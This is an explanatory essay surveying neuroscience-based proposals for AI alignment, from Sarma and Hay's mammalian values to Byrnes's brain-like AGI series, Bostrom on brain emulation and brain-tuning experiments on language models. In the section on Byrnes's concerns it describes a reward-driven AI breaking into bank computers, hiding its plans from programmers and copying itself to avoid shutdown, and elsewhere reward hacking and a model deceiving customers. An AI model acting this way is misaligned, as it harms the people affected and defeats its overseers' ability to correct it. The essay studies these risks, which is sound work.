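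How much a mammalian starting point helps depends on the alternative. In 2016, that was often a program with almost no information about people. A modern language model has learned from text, without a theory of mammalian emotion, that most families don't eat their cats. A mammalian starting point would now have to improve on what an AI can learn from text. It could help where people's writing is a poor guide to their motives. Sarma and Hay offer no experiment that would show this, though they do suggest running inverse reinforcement learning on videos of people and videos of other mammals, then comparing the inferred goals.

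### Bias and design

Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis, so they don't expect an AI to develop mammalian values merely because it is intelligent. They call that expectation anthropomorphic bias. Their usual example is the Hollywood robot that resents its makers and wants to enslave them, but the bias can also make people hopeful. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* lists intuitions that mislead people about AI, including the belief that kindness and deference are natural.

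Anthropomorphic design means deliberately building a particular system to share important features with the human mind. It only makes sense to someone who rejects the anthropomorphic bias of assuming that every intelligent machine has human features, since if that were true there would be no need to build them in.

Sarma and Hay's proposal combines two designs that have different consequences. The first includes the mammalian systems in the AI's model of people. The second makes them part of the AI's own motives, which seems to be what "mammalian values merged with AI cognition" means. The cat example concerns only the first design. To understand a family argument, an AI needs to know that people get angry (the RAGE system), but it doesn't need to be capable of anger itself. An AI that could predict human compassion perfectly but felt none might use its knowledge to manipulate people.

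### Testing for safety on simulated animals

Two years later, Sarma and colleagues combined the mammalian proposal with their plan for simulating worms, flies and zebrafish. Their second claim is that alignment research could benefit from comparing the brains of different animals and from neuropsychology, which they define broadly as the study of how behaviour relates to the brain's structure. They also divide human values differently, into three parts. The first is rewards shared by all mammals, to which they now add curiosity and the acquisition of skills. The second is rewards that humans have elaborated in their own way, such as storytelling, gift-giving and belonging to a group. The third comes from people thinking about their values over thousands of years.

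This version is better because it allows for the possibility that people have inborn social motives that other mammals lack. It also makes the designer's job harder, since researchers can't use rats to study the neurons behind storytelling.

The third claim is that the two lines of research would help each other. AI safety researchers already use small simulated worlds to test whether a program has a particular safety property, such as allowing people to interrupt it. Sarma and colleagues want to run similar tests on simulated animals. They are especially interested in reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing what the reward was for, as the simulated cheetahs did when they slid on their backs. They consider addiction the animal equivalent and ask whether some species are more prone to it. If so, researchers could look for the reason in the simulated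 brains, then add a module that protects against addiction, whether or not any real animal has one.

This experiment is a good one, but today's simulations cannot run it. Addiction depends on dopamine and lasting changes to synapses. The whole-brain fly model captures neither, so it could not become addicted to a drug. Sarma and colleagues admit that moving from simple test worlds to realistic nervous systems would be a very large undertaking. Even a successful test on a fly would be weak evidence about a machine that can reason about the test.

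### Checking the psychology first

A value system based on neuropsychology is only as reliable as the findings it uses. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) address this concern in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* because attempts to repeat published experiments had often failed. In the best-known attempt, a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and found a statistically significant effect in only about 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals.

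Sarma, Hay and Safron propose a project to find and replicate the results that matter most for understanding human values. They call these "linchpin" results, because confirming one would make a whole body of work more believable. Researchers would nominate studies on an open website and debate them, perhaps with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their opinions over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. By 2018 the three had set up a page on the Open Science Framework to collect suggestions.

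Repeating the experiments would be worthwhile because a confident mistake about human motives in the table of starting assumptions would be worse than no assumption at all. But repetition settles only some disputes. The three authors recognise that scientists who agree on the data may still disagree about what an emotion is, and suggest workshops and special journal issues for those arguments. The most important disagreement about Panksepp's systems is of this kind.

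### Do emotions have circuits of their own?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks emotions such as fear and anger are mostly not inborn programs. On this view, the brain constructs an emotion by interpreting sensations from the body using concepts it has learned, largely from other people. It can interpret a pounding heart as fear in a dark street or as excitement at a concert. Sarma, Hay and Safron report that Barrett also doubts much of the evidence for inborn emotions, because it may rest on questionable interpretations, unreliable methods and studies that don't generalise.

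Joseph LeDoux, who did some of the central research on how the amygdala responds to threats, makes a narrower objection. In a 2016 paper, LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine distinguish the circuits that make an animal freeze and raise its heart rate from those that produce the conscious feeling of fear, which they expect to involve the cortex. A rat may therefore freeze without feeling anything much like human fear.

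LeDoux's objection is a minor problem for this approach to AI, because a designer who wants a machine to avoid danger or protect people needs the circuits that drive behaviour, whatever produces the feeling. Barrett's is more serious. If human anger and love are mostly learned concepts, copying the subcortical circuits would give a machine raw material for emotions but not the emotions themselves, and the culture in which it learned would matter much more than Sarma and Hay suppose.

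Both sides could be partly right. Both agree that animals have some inborn reactions and that culture affects how people describe their feelings. The neat match between seven circuits and seven English words is doubtful, but an AI designer can do without it. The designer needs a description of what the inborn circuits compute, whatever they are called.

### The emotional core and the thinking cap

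Sarma and Hay also rely on a picture of the brain in which cognition sits on top of emotion. They quote Panksepp and Biven, who describe the neocortex as a "thinking cap" above the emotional circuits. This picture is convenient for engineers because it suggests they could keep the emotional circuits and replace the neocortex with an AI.

It resembles the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean developed and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In that theory, evolution added a "limbic" layer to a reptile's brain, and then the neocortex. The evolutionary story is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) reports that evolution elaborated the old circuits and added new ones, while many ancient circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord remained essential. The cortex controls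 behaviour indirectly, by influencing older movement centres through the neurons in one of its layers.

Panksepp's own list of emotional systems crosses the boundary between subcortex and cortex, since the PANIC/GRIEF system includes the anterior cingulate, which is in the cortex. Engineers can still build a machine with separate parts for motivation and thought, whether or not the brain separates them. But they can't assume that the brain contains a ready-made, clearly bounded motivational module to which any AI could be attached.

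A faithful copy of the mammalian systems would include the unpleasant ones, such as RAGE. Mammals fight over rank, territory and mates, and a male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs. Sarma and Hay want the machine to be compatible with people, but they give no method for choosing among the seven systems or for predicting the effect of leaving one out. If CARE shares some circuitry with unwanted drives, removing those drives may damage CARE.

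### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to explain what the motivational circuits compute in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), much of which he revised in January 2026. By brain-like AGI he means software that can do what people do because it uses similar algorithms. The first post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, explains that such software needn't have spiking neurons and could leave out whole parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, since some people born without one hold jobs and live independently.

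The third post, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch". The learning subsystem, which does, makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. At birth its connections are more or less random, so its outputs are useless and improve only with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains specific evolved instructions encoded in the genome, such as "when cold, get goosebumps".

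The steering subsystem can act alone. Mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark, expanding blob overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Evolution could not have wired this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex organises itself during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent birds. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes sights, tastes and smells in two places. In flies, smells similarly go both to a region that learns and to one that produces inborn responses.

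The steering subsystem's most important job is to train the learning subsystem by sending out signals that function as rewards. These signals explain how roughly similar learning algorithms can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a person who wants to be popular. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex.

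Byrnes's account keeps the most useful part of Sarma and Hay's picture but drops the idea of a rational cortex on an emotional core. It places the amygdala, which Panksepp counts among the emotional circuits, in the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem doesn't hold values in any form that a person would recognise, and it doesn't represent concepts such as debt or justice. Byrnes therefore doesn't expect inborn drives to match English words for emotions one to one, so he avoids one of the claims that Barrett criticises.

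The weakest point is the claim about how much of the brain learns from scratch. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes's summary of the 2026 changes, lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who probably disagree, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Zador's argument that animals are born knowing most of what they need is compatible with either view, as long as the hypothalamus and brainstem can account for the inborn skills in Byrnes's version. But if part of the cortex has built-in knowledge or motives, copying its learning algorithm and adding the right rewards would not be enough to produce human values.

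### Why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be dangerous

A machine with a brain's learning algorithms could have alien goals, because a programmer could copy the learning subsystem and write a completely new steering subsystem. Byrnes sorts the drives that might go into the new subsystem as follows.

| Drives | Examples | In a brain-like AGI by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and speech | Yes |
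| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | No |
| Drives that no animal has | Increase a bank balance, invent a better solar cell | Yes |

He expects developers to take the shortest route to a capable machine. They will need to give it curiosity, at least early in training, because a machine that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. They won't need to give it compassion, which nobody knows how to program anyway. They will add whatever reward fits the task, such as rewarding an AI for increasing a bank balance if they want it to make money.

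Rewarding an AI for increasing a bank balance will work well at first, because the simplest way for a weak AI to do so is to do something useful. A more capable one could borrow money it doesn't intend to repay, or break into the bank's computers. Today, programmers deal with such behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes argues that this stops working once the AI can plan around its programmers. If it expects them to shut it down when they see what it is doing, it has a reason to hide its plans and copy itself elsewhere. He therefore expects a long run of impressive and profitable systems before anything goes badly wrong.

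Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't require compassion, citing high-functioning sociopaths as evidence. They can master science, language and long-term plans, and can correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but honour doesn't motivate them. He has known only a couple of them well, too few to be a scientific sample, and he concedes that they have some social instincts. But his argument requires only that an intelligent agent can understand ethics without caring about it.

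Byrnes uses the same reasoning against Hawkins, who has argued that a copy of the neocortex would be harmless because, like a map on a table, it has no goals of its own. Byrnes agrees about the map but points out that nobody wants an AI that does nothing. If the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would make random moves forever. Anyone who wants a neocortex to do something has to give it a source of goals, and the machine's safety then depends largely on that source.

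Language models seem to count against this warning, since they usually follow instructions sensibly without having a hypothalamus. Byrnes replies that they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, so they pick up human ways of behaving along with the knowledge, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn mainly by pursuing rewards. He also thinks imitation limits language models to things people can already do, but this looks weak now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His first point is stronger, but it limits the warning to machines that learn mainly from rewards. The warning applies more to language models as developers add more reinforcement learning to them.

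In using the word "default", Byrnes also predicts that developers will be in a hurry and will treat motivation as a detail. Developers who take his series seriously might act differently, and he presumably wrote it to persuade them to.

### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

*Two paths forward*, the twelfth post in the series, describes two ways developers could avoid this outcome. To build a "controlled" AGI, they would decide what it should want, such as to design a solar cell without causing a disaster, and use rewards, inspection of its internal workings and other techniques to make it want that. To build a "social-instinct" AGI, they would work out which inborn drives lead people to behave morally and install an edited version of them. They would trust the machine because of where its goals came from, without knowing exactly what the goals were.

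Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both approaches. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, because people show that such a system can exist, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. The approaches can also be combined. For example, an AGI built for a single task might have some social instincts as a safeguard in case its main goal was badly specified.

The editing would remove drives such as rage, spite and the lust for power. Sarma and Hay left out this step, and whether it is feasible depends on how the brain's circuits are arranged. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024, Byrnes suggested that one circuit makes us feel compassion for people we like and spite towards people we hate. He now thinks the circuits for compassion and for enjoying others' misfortunes are separable, so a designer could strengthen one and weaken the other,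 but he expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

Carefully copying human drives into an AGI would not guarantee good values. Its builders could not predict its behaviour just by looking at humans, because it would have no human childhood, its copied drives would be incomplete, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce a conscience, which Byrnes describes as a textbook nobody has written. Even if they succeeded, companies might gain a competitive advantage by replacing generous machines with selfish ones.

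Bringing up an AI in a loving family, as people often suggest, might help, but only if the AI had inborn drives like those that make children respond to a good upbringing. Byrnes points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and some have lost limbs. Even with the right drives, the process would be slow. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times as fast as a person and so could live through 20 years in about a week, but 3,000 consecutive hours of real-time conversation would alone take four months. He suggests that it could learn much of what it needs from videos, with labels indicating whom to admire.

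### How a brain might know that someone else is in pain

Byrnes's main unsolved problem is how the steering subsystem can reward kindness when it has no concept of another person. All of a person's knowledge about friends is in the cortex, stored as patterns that the cortex learned. The genome cannot contain an instruction to reward the pattern that means "my friend is happy", because that pattern isn't determined until the cortex learns it.

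His hypothesis works in steps:

1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of someone".
2. Another part of the brain learns which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany that signal. Afterwards, just remembering a friend is enough to switch it on.
3. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. If the cortex is imagining the friend's pain at that moment, any feeling it reports belongs to the friend.
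4. The steering subsystem uses the report to produce a reward or a punishment, depending on whether one likes the person.

The same mechanism could explain why people want approval. If it feels good when a friend is pleased, it should also feel good when the friend is pleased while thinking about you. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval drives people to pursue status and accounts for much of their obedience to social norms. He suspects that a separate drive to be feared leads people to seek dominance.

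The hypothesis is more useful to engineers than the name CARE because they could try to program it. But it is still mostly speculation. Byrnes is confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the third, but he considers his accounts of particular instincts oversimplified at best. In May he posted a third version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he still describes as a sketch.

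### Inferring the brain's reward functions

Researchers could also study a brain's behaviour, activity and structure to work out what rewards it pursues, and then give an AI similar objectives. Mineault and colleagues include this among their proposals for using neuroscience in AI safety.

Behaviour alone can't show which reward function an animal has, because many reward functions lead to the same actions. Suppose a mouse carries her pups back to the nest whenever they cry. She might find it rewarding that the pups are safe or that the noise stops. Either reward would produce the same behaviour until she had another way to stop the noise. An AI with the first reward would look after a crying child, but one with the second might soundproof the room instead.

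A better method is to find the neurons that produce the motivation and switch them on or off. Byrnes notes that experimenters have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise aggression, and others that organise parenting. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard reported two more groups in mice. One becomes active when a mouse is isolated and drives it to seek company. The other becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions and reduces that need, much as eating reduces hunger. Touch was necessary to satisfy the need.

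Designing a reward function for a social machine would require results like this. The finding supports Panksepp's view that separation activates a motivational system deep in the brain, although the circuit is not quite where the table puts PANIC/GRIEF. The cells are in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, which is also where Byrnes had guessed the signal for "thinking of someone" might be, but the experiment didn't test for that signal. A drive for company also differs greatly from concern for others' welfare, and a machine that had only the drive for company might refuse to let people leave.

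In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that AI researchers have also neglected their side of the problem, because they study how to maximise rewards but seldom ask which rewards would make an AI care about people. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he writes that human social instincts seem to prove that such rewards exist. In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that a team already has a powerful and callous brain-like AGI and asks him what code to write for its reward function. He is still working on the answer.

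Neuroscientists could begin testing Byrnes's hypothesis without an AGI. He suggests that they find one of the brainstem's inborn detectors for other animals of the same species, such as the face detector, trace where its signals go, and examine those places one at a time.

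## Whether a machine modelled on the human brain would be safer

Someone who copied a whole human brain would not have to write compassion as a reward function, a problem Byrnes is still working on. The copy would include whatever circuits make people compassionate, even if nobody understood them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives three reasons why an emulation might be safer than an AI built from scratch, but he has doubts about all of them.

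### Familiar minds, human motives and a slower change

People already know a lot about what human minds can and can't do. An emulation of a good chemist would presumably be good at chemistry and no better than the original at ancient Greek, whereas a new kind of AI might have talents or blind spots that nobody expected. Bostrom finds this argument plausible if the builders don't modify the emulation. But they would probably want to make it cleverer, and nobody knows how a human mind would respond to a cortex with twice as many neurons. Careful programmers might be able to design an AI so that they could predict both its present behaviour and the effects of upgrades.

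An emulation might also inherit human motives, as Bostrom had already suggested in 2012. He agrees that it would be less likely than other machines to care only about making paperclips or finding digits of pi, but he thinks capturing a person's values might require a very accurate emulation. Even a perfect one might not be reassuring, since people can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel".

The last reason is that the takeoff, Bostrom's term for the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might be slower. That would give people more time to notice mistakes and correct them. Emulations use computing power inefficiently, so there might be little spare hardware for the first one to exploit. They might also become faster and more numerous without becoming much cleverer. Bostrom isn't convinced that the takeoff would be slower, and he worries that a slow one would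 leave several rival powers in control of the technology.

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, raises the possibility that emulation would arrive more abruptly than AI. For example, an emulation missing one important plasticity rule might be useless, and adding the rule could turn it into a working mind that its owners could copy as many times as their computers allowed.

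Bostrom expects people to see emulation coming, because it needs fast scanners, tracing software and good models of neurons, all of which take years of visible work. An AI breakthrough could come from one unexpected idea. He wrote in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, and the present state of brain mapping suggests he was right. But knowing that the technology is coming would not help anyone predict how the first emulated mind will behave.

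Bostrom's greatest worry is that research on emulation would first produce what he calls neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular brain. Engineers could make it work without understanding it, as they could with an emulation, but it would not have human motives by default. He therefore expects it to be less safe, on average, than AI designed from scratch. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the same three routes and argues that a machine loosely based on the brain would be messier than one built from scratch and so harder to align. If they are right, many proposals to copy the mammalian design follow the most dangerous of the three routes, unless the builders understand the brain's motives as well as its learning rules.

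### Cruel, altered and powerful copies

An exact copy of a murderer's brain would count as a fully successful emulation, so the argument from human motives works only if the builders choose whom to copy. People's long experience of judging one another's character would help them choose, and a candidate could have decades of good conduct behind them. Mineault and colleagues are wary even of copying someone like Gandhi, because identical twins can lead very different lives, and a copy that received different inputs from the original might also behave differently.

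Emulating a person chosen for their good conduct is the safest version of the plan and one of the hardest to carry out. A species-generic emulation would be enough for AGI, but it would have no past conduct to judge. To benefit from a particular person's record, the builders would have to reproduce that person's memories and habits, which probably requires a more detailed scan.

One reader of *Superintelligence 27* suggested looking to elephants instead of humans, because elephants are intelligent herbivores that don't hunt or wage war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

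A copy of a kind person could also go wrong if its chemistry were slightly inaccurate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, warns that uploading someone might produce a person who is in effect drunk or insane. A more worrying possibility is that the copy's motives change but its intelligence mostly doesn't, as can happen to people who take Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of those taking such drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7% of the others.

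The builders of an emulation would notice if it couldn't speak or add, but they might not notice if it felt a little less guilt than the original, because it would still pass every test of intelligence. The emulation would also be ready for paid work before its character was accurate, so its owners would have a reason to stop improving it before then.

Even an accurate copy of a kind person would face a situation that no person has faced. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict how a person would act after a great increase in intelligence, in radically unfamiliar surroundings, with a chance to take over the world. In one of his examples, emulations that run 100,000 times as fast as people work on AI safety for six months of ordinary time, which would be 50,000 years for them. The longest human life on record is 122 years, so there is no evidence of what anyone's character would be like after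 50,000 years.

Such speeds look out of reach with present technology, because messages take too long to cross a large computer. The 2026 essay puts the limit at around five times human speed, which would turn the six months into two and a half years. Copying is a more immediate problem. If each of ten officials independently has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse some power, the chance that all ten would be willing is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the ten are fresh copies of the same person, the chance is close to 10%, because whatever tempts one will probably tempt them all. An organisation of copies would lack much of the protection that people get from watching one another.

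One advantage of emulating a person over appointing one is that the builders could test the copy beforehand. They could put it in 1,000 staged situations in which it could seize power, restoring its earlier state after each one. If it refused every time, they could be about 95% confident that it would give in to similar temptations less than 0.3% of the time. This assumes that the copy never realised the situations were staged. Repeatedly deceiving an emulated person might also be cruel. Developers can test other AI systems in the same way, so this isn't an advantage over them.

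A machine could also have human perception without human motives. For example, a robot might have a visual system copied from a person's and a reward for increasing a bank balance. It would recognise people in fog, and a few stickers on a road sign would not confuse it. It would have fewer accidents than a robot with worse eyesight, but it would also be better at committing robbery to increase the balance.

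### Eight proposals from neuroscience

Mineault and colleagues keep these problems apart in their survey, which they wrote as a roadmap for neuroscientists and for people who fund AI safety. They use a framework that DeepMind researchers published in 2018. It divides technical safety into three parts:

- Robustness means coping safely with unexpected inputs, including ones that an attacker has designed. A robust system also knows when it is uncertain.
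- Specification means giving the system the right aim, so that it does what people meant and doesn't exploit a badly worded instruction or reward.
- Assurance means being able to check that the system works as intended, for example by examining its internal activity.

The robot with good eyesight is strong on robustness and fails on specification. The roadmap's eight proposals also differ in which part they address.

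| What researchers would do | Main aim |
|---|---|
| Train models of the senses on brain recordings, find out what makes them reliable and build it into AI | Robustness |
| Train models on animals' brain activity and behaviour, then give them virtual bodies | Simulation |
| Build biophysically realistic simulations from connectomes and recordings | Simulation |
| Scale up psychologists' models of how people reason about probabilities | Simulation, assurance |
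| Train existing AI further on brain data | Specification, robustness |
| Train AI in stages that follow the evolution of animals | Specification |
| Infer the objectives that the brain's learning pursues | Specification |
| Use neuroscientists' methods to examine AI systems | Assurance |

"Simulation" means trying to reproduce a mind with all its safety-relevant properties at once, so success would help with all three parts. Mineault and colleagues assess how much each idea could improve safety and whether it is feasible. They prefer ideas that would improve safety without making AI much more capable, because a method that mostly adds capability could increase the danger.

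The case that a machine modelled on the human brain would be safer rests partly on evidence. Animals and people cope well with situations unlike any they have met before. Researchers have used methods from neuroscience to examine artificial networks, and ideas from the brain to defend image-recognition programs against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause large mistakes.

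The larger claims are conjectures. Mineault and colleagues suggest that evolution built constraints into the brain that let people learn from society and take part in it, and that engineers may be able to transfer them to AI. Nobody has identified most of these constraints, let alone transferred them. It is equally uncertain whether a detailed simulation would reproduce all of a person's safety-relevant properties, since no such simulation exists. According to the roadmap, many of the proposals are embryonic and often come from white papers, blog posts and short talks.

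### Whether more constraints make a system safer

The roadmap recommends working at all of Marr's levels together, using as much data as possible. It argues that data on the brain's tasks, activity and wiring would each constrain the model, and that together these constraints would produce a safer system. A body adds constraints too, because a model that controls one has to produce both plausible neural activity and effective movements.

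Many different programs can pass the same test of ability, and some of them would be dangerous. If developers also require a program to match a brain, they rule many of the candidates out. This makes the remaining ones safer on average only if it rules out dangerous programs more often than safe ones:

odds of safety afterwards = odds before × (share of safe programs that match ÷ share of unsafe programs that match)

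As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 possible programs can do a job and 100 of them are safe. If 90% of the safe programs match some brain data but only 10% of the unsafe ones do, then 90 of each remain, and the chance of picking a safe one rises from 10% to 50%. If 90% of both kinds match, 90 safe and 810 unsafe programs remain. The data have ruled out 100 programs, but the chance of picking a safe one is still 10%.

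Safety therefore depends on which brain data the developers use. Recordings from the visual cortex should rule out programs that mistake a panda for a gibbon when a few pixels change, because brains don't do that. They probably wouldn't rule out cruel programs, because kind and cruel people seem to see in much the same way. Brain recordings from people deciding whether to keep a promise might work better, as might measurements of the hypothalamic circuits that Byrnes wants to understand.

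The safety this method can provide is also limited, because a cruel person's brain satisfies every constraint that all human brains satisfy. If developers narrowed the candidates to systems exactly like human minds, the remaining risk would be that of giving a randomly chosen person control of a superintelligence. Few people would accept that risk, though it might be much smaller than the risk from an alien mind.

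As with the models of the crab's stomach circuit, matching the data doesn't guarantee that the rest of the system is right. Developers would have to test it in situations the recordings didn't cover.

### Training AI on brain data

Of the eight proposals, further training on brain data is the easiest to test now, and some of the best evidence for it concerns vision. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at photographs. They then trained an image-recognition network to treat two pictures as similar when the mouse neurons responded to them similarly. The network recognised ordinary pictures as well as before, did substantially better on noisy ones and became harder to fool with adversarial attacks.

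Joel Dapello and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with recordings from six macaques. As their networks became more like the monkeys' brains, they made mistakes more like people's and resisted attacks better. These gains extended to new styles of picture, but not to kinds of object that were missing from the recordings. The results support the narrowing argument for perception, as long as the brain data cover the situations where people will use the system.

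Researchers have since tried this with language. Their papers use "brain alignment" to mean how well a model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity when the model and the person receive the same words. The term does not refer to whether the model shares the person's values.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, worked with three small language models, the largest of which had about a billion adjustable numbers. They used two sets of MRI scans of brain activity. One set came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, with 1,211 images for each person, and the other came from six people reading stories from a radio show. They trained the models on the same text in three ways:

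- The "brain-tuned" version learned to predict the scans better.
- The "misaligned" version learned to be as uninformative as possible about the scans without getting worse at predicting words.
- The control went through the same procedure as the misaligned version, but with the scans in a shuffled order, so they no longer matched the text.

Merlin and Toneva compared the versions on more than 200 sets of language problems, covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer passages, and counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant. Overall, the control won significantly more often than the misaligned version. The brain-tuned version won more often than the control with every combination of model and scans, and its clearest gains were in grammar and meaning.

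These results are less impressive than they sound. Win rates show how often one version beat another, but not by how much, so the benefit could be tiny. Making GPT-2, one of the three models, misaligned had no consistent effect with the radio stories, and the effect just missed statistical significance with *Harry Potter*. The control may also have been too easy to beat, because pushing a model away from shuffled scans could itself damage the model. The original models, which had none of this extra training, are a fairer comparison, and the brain-tuned versions beat them in most settings but lost in some.

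It is also unclear what the misaligned models had lost. A reader's brain activity depends partly on what the words mean, so a model that discards everything related to the scans will probably lose some of its knowledge of meaning. Using another detailed record of how people respond to text, such as their eye movements, instead of the scans might have similar effects.

The reported effects are larger for speech models. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes training a model on scans of several people who listened to the same recordings. This improved the prediction of brain activity by up to 50%, including for new people and recordings, and reliable predictions for a new person needed only a fifth as much scanning. Since the model was trained to predict brain activity, these results show that researchers can make models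 more brain-like with less scanning, but they don't show that such models are safer.

Neither language experiment measured honesty, concern for others or resistance to manipulation. Merlin and Toneva found an improvement in language skill, and Mineault and colleagues wanted safety researchers not to rely on that kind of benefit. An experiment on values could use the same three-way design with scans of people responding to someone in distress, then test whether the models treat people differently when the models could gain by harming them.

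### Copying only the good parts

Because humans are often unsafe themselves, Mineault and colleagues would copy only selected properties of the mind. They name the robustness of human perception, the capacity for cooperation, and "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others believe and want). This plan assumes that researchers can break the mind into separate computations and understand each one on its own.

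The assumption looks sound for perception. Li's network became more robust by using data from mice, and nobody suggests that it also acquired a mouse's motives.

Social abilities are more difficult. Theory of mind helps a nurse comfort a patient and a fraudster choose a victim. Soldiers cooperate closely to kill other people, and members of a group often help one another more when they have a common enemy. If the brain uses the same circuits for loyalty to a group and hostility towards outsiders, copying the loyalty will also copy the hostility. If it uses different circuits, designers can leave out the hostility, but they can't assume that kindness will come with the abilities they copy. Byrnes's example of sociopaths, who understand other people's feelings without caring about them, suggests that some of these traits can exist separately.

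Copying a human mind without its bad parts requires knowing what each part does and what depends on it. Selective copying therefore gives up the main attraction of emulation, which was that builders could get human motives without understanding them. Mineault and colleagues hope that better tools for examining artificial networks will one day let engineers steer even a detailed simulation of a whole brain, but they call this speculative.

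### Comparison with language models

Language models have made it harder to argue for copying a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that models trained on so much human writing already contain a rich picture of human values and moral reasoning. Researchers who want to know more can interview living people, whereas scanning someone's brain in enough detail for an emulation would kill that person. The paper also predicts that developers will see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will put far more effort into testing it.

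The point about values is right about what a machine knows, but it doesn't settle what the machine will be motivated to do. For example, a language model can explain why it is wrong to deceive a customer and still deceive one.

The point about inspection is also strong. Engineers could read every voltage and synapse in a simulated brain, which no neuroscientist can do with a living one, and they could draw on a century of research into what the different regions do, but interpreting the numbers would be hard. Language models are easier to study mainly because they already exist, so researchers can retrain one, remove a component and run the same test thousands of times. Researchers also control a language model's design, while the designers of an emulation would have to accept whatever arrangement evolution and one person's life had produced.

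An emulation would still have one advantage if it worked. A language model may behave kindly because it learned to imitate kind people's writing, and, like the model trained on a diary, it may behave differently from those people in situations the writing didn't cover. An accurate emulation would be kind for the same reasons as the original person, so its kindness should carry over to new situations about as well as theirs would. But its accuracy would be hard to check, because the person will have died in the scan, so nobody could spend several months comparing how the person and the copy behave in the same new situations.

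## Whether brain emulation could arrive in time, and what partial results would do

An accurate copy of a kind person could help people through the arrival of powerful AI only if it existed in time. Other AI already meets some definitions of AGI, so emulation would have to follow soon enough to make a difference. Research towards emulation could also do good or harm long before anyone emulated a human brain.

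### Forecasts of arrival

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap's assumptions into odds for each year. A Monte Carlo model picks random values for whatever its author doesn't know, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 imaginary futures, each in five steps:

1. Pick a level of detail, usually near that of electrical models of neurons, and look up the computing power it needs.
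2. Pick a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and find the year when it would buy that much computing power.
3. Pick a year within the next thirty for serious work on scanning whole brains to begin, and add about ten years for it to succeed.
4. Pick a separate and much more uncertain delay for learning to turn a scan into a working model.
5. Take the latest of the three dates.

Of the futures that produced an emulation, a quarter did so by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became good enough. When Sandberg used a different record of past computer prices, the halfway date moved only five years earlier, to 2059, but the share of futures without an emulation rose to 51%.

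Sandberg warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses. One of its results is also out of date. Computing power arrived last in 56% of the model's futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, but computers have since improved roughly on schedule while the other two have lagged. Which technology arrives last affects how much warning people would get. If it were computing power, researchers would emulate small animals years before they had enough of it to emulate a person. If it were neuroscience, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, and by then there might be enough hardware to run many copies of an emulation at once.

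Maximilian Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, published newer estimates with Asimov Press in 2026. He thinks researchers could build an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and he would allow ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, so a human emulation might not arrive until the end of the century.

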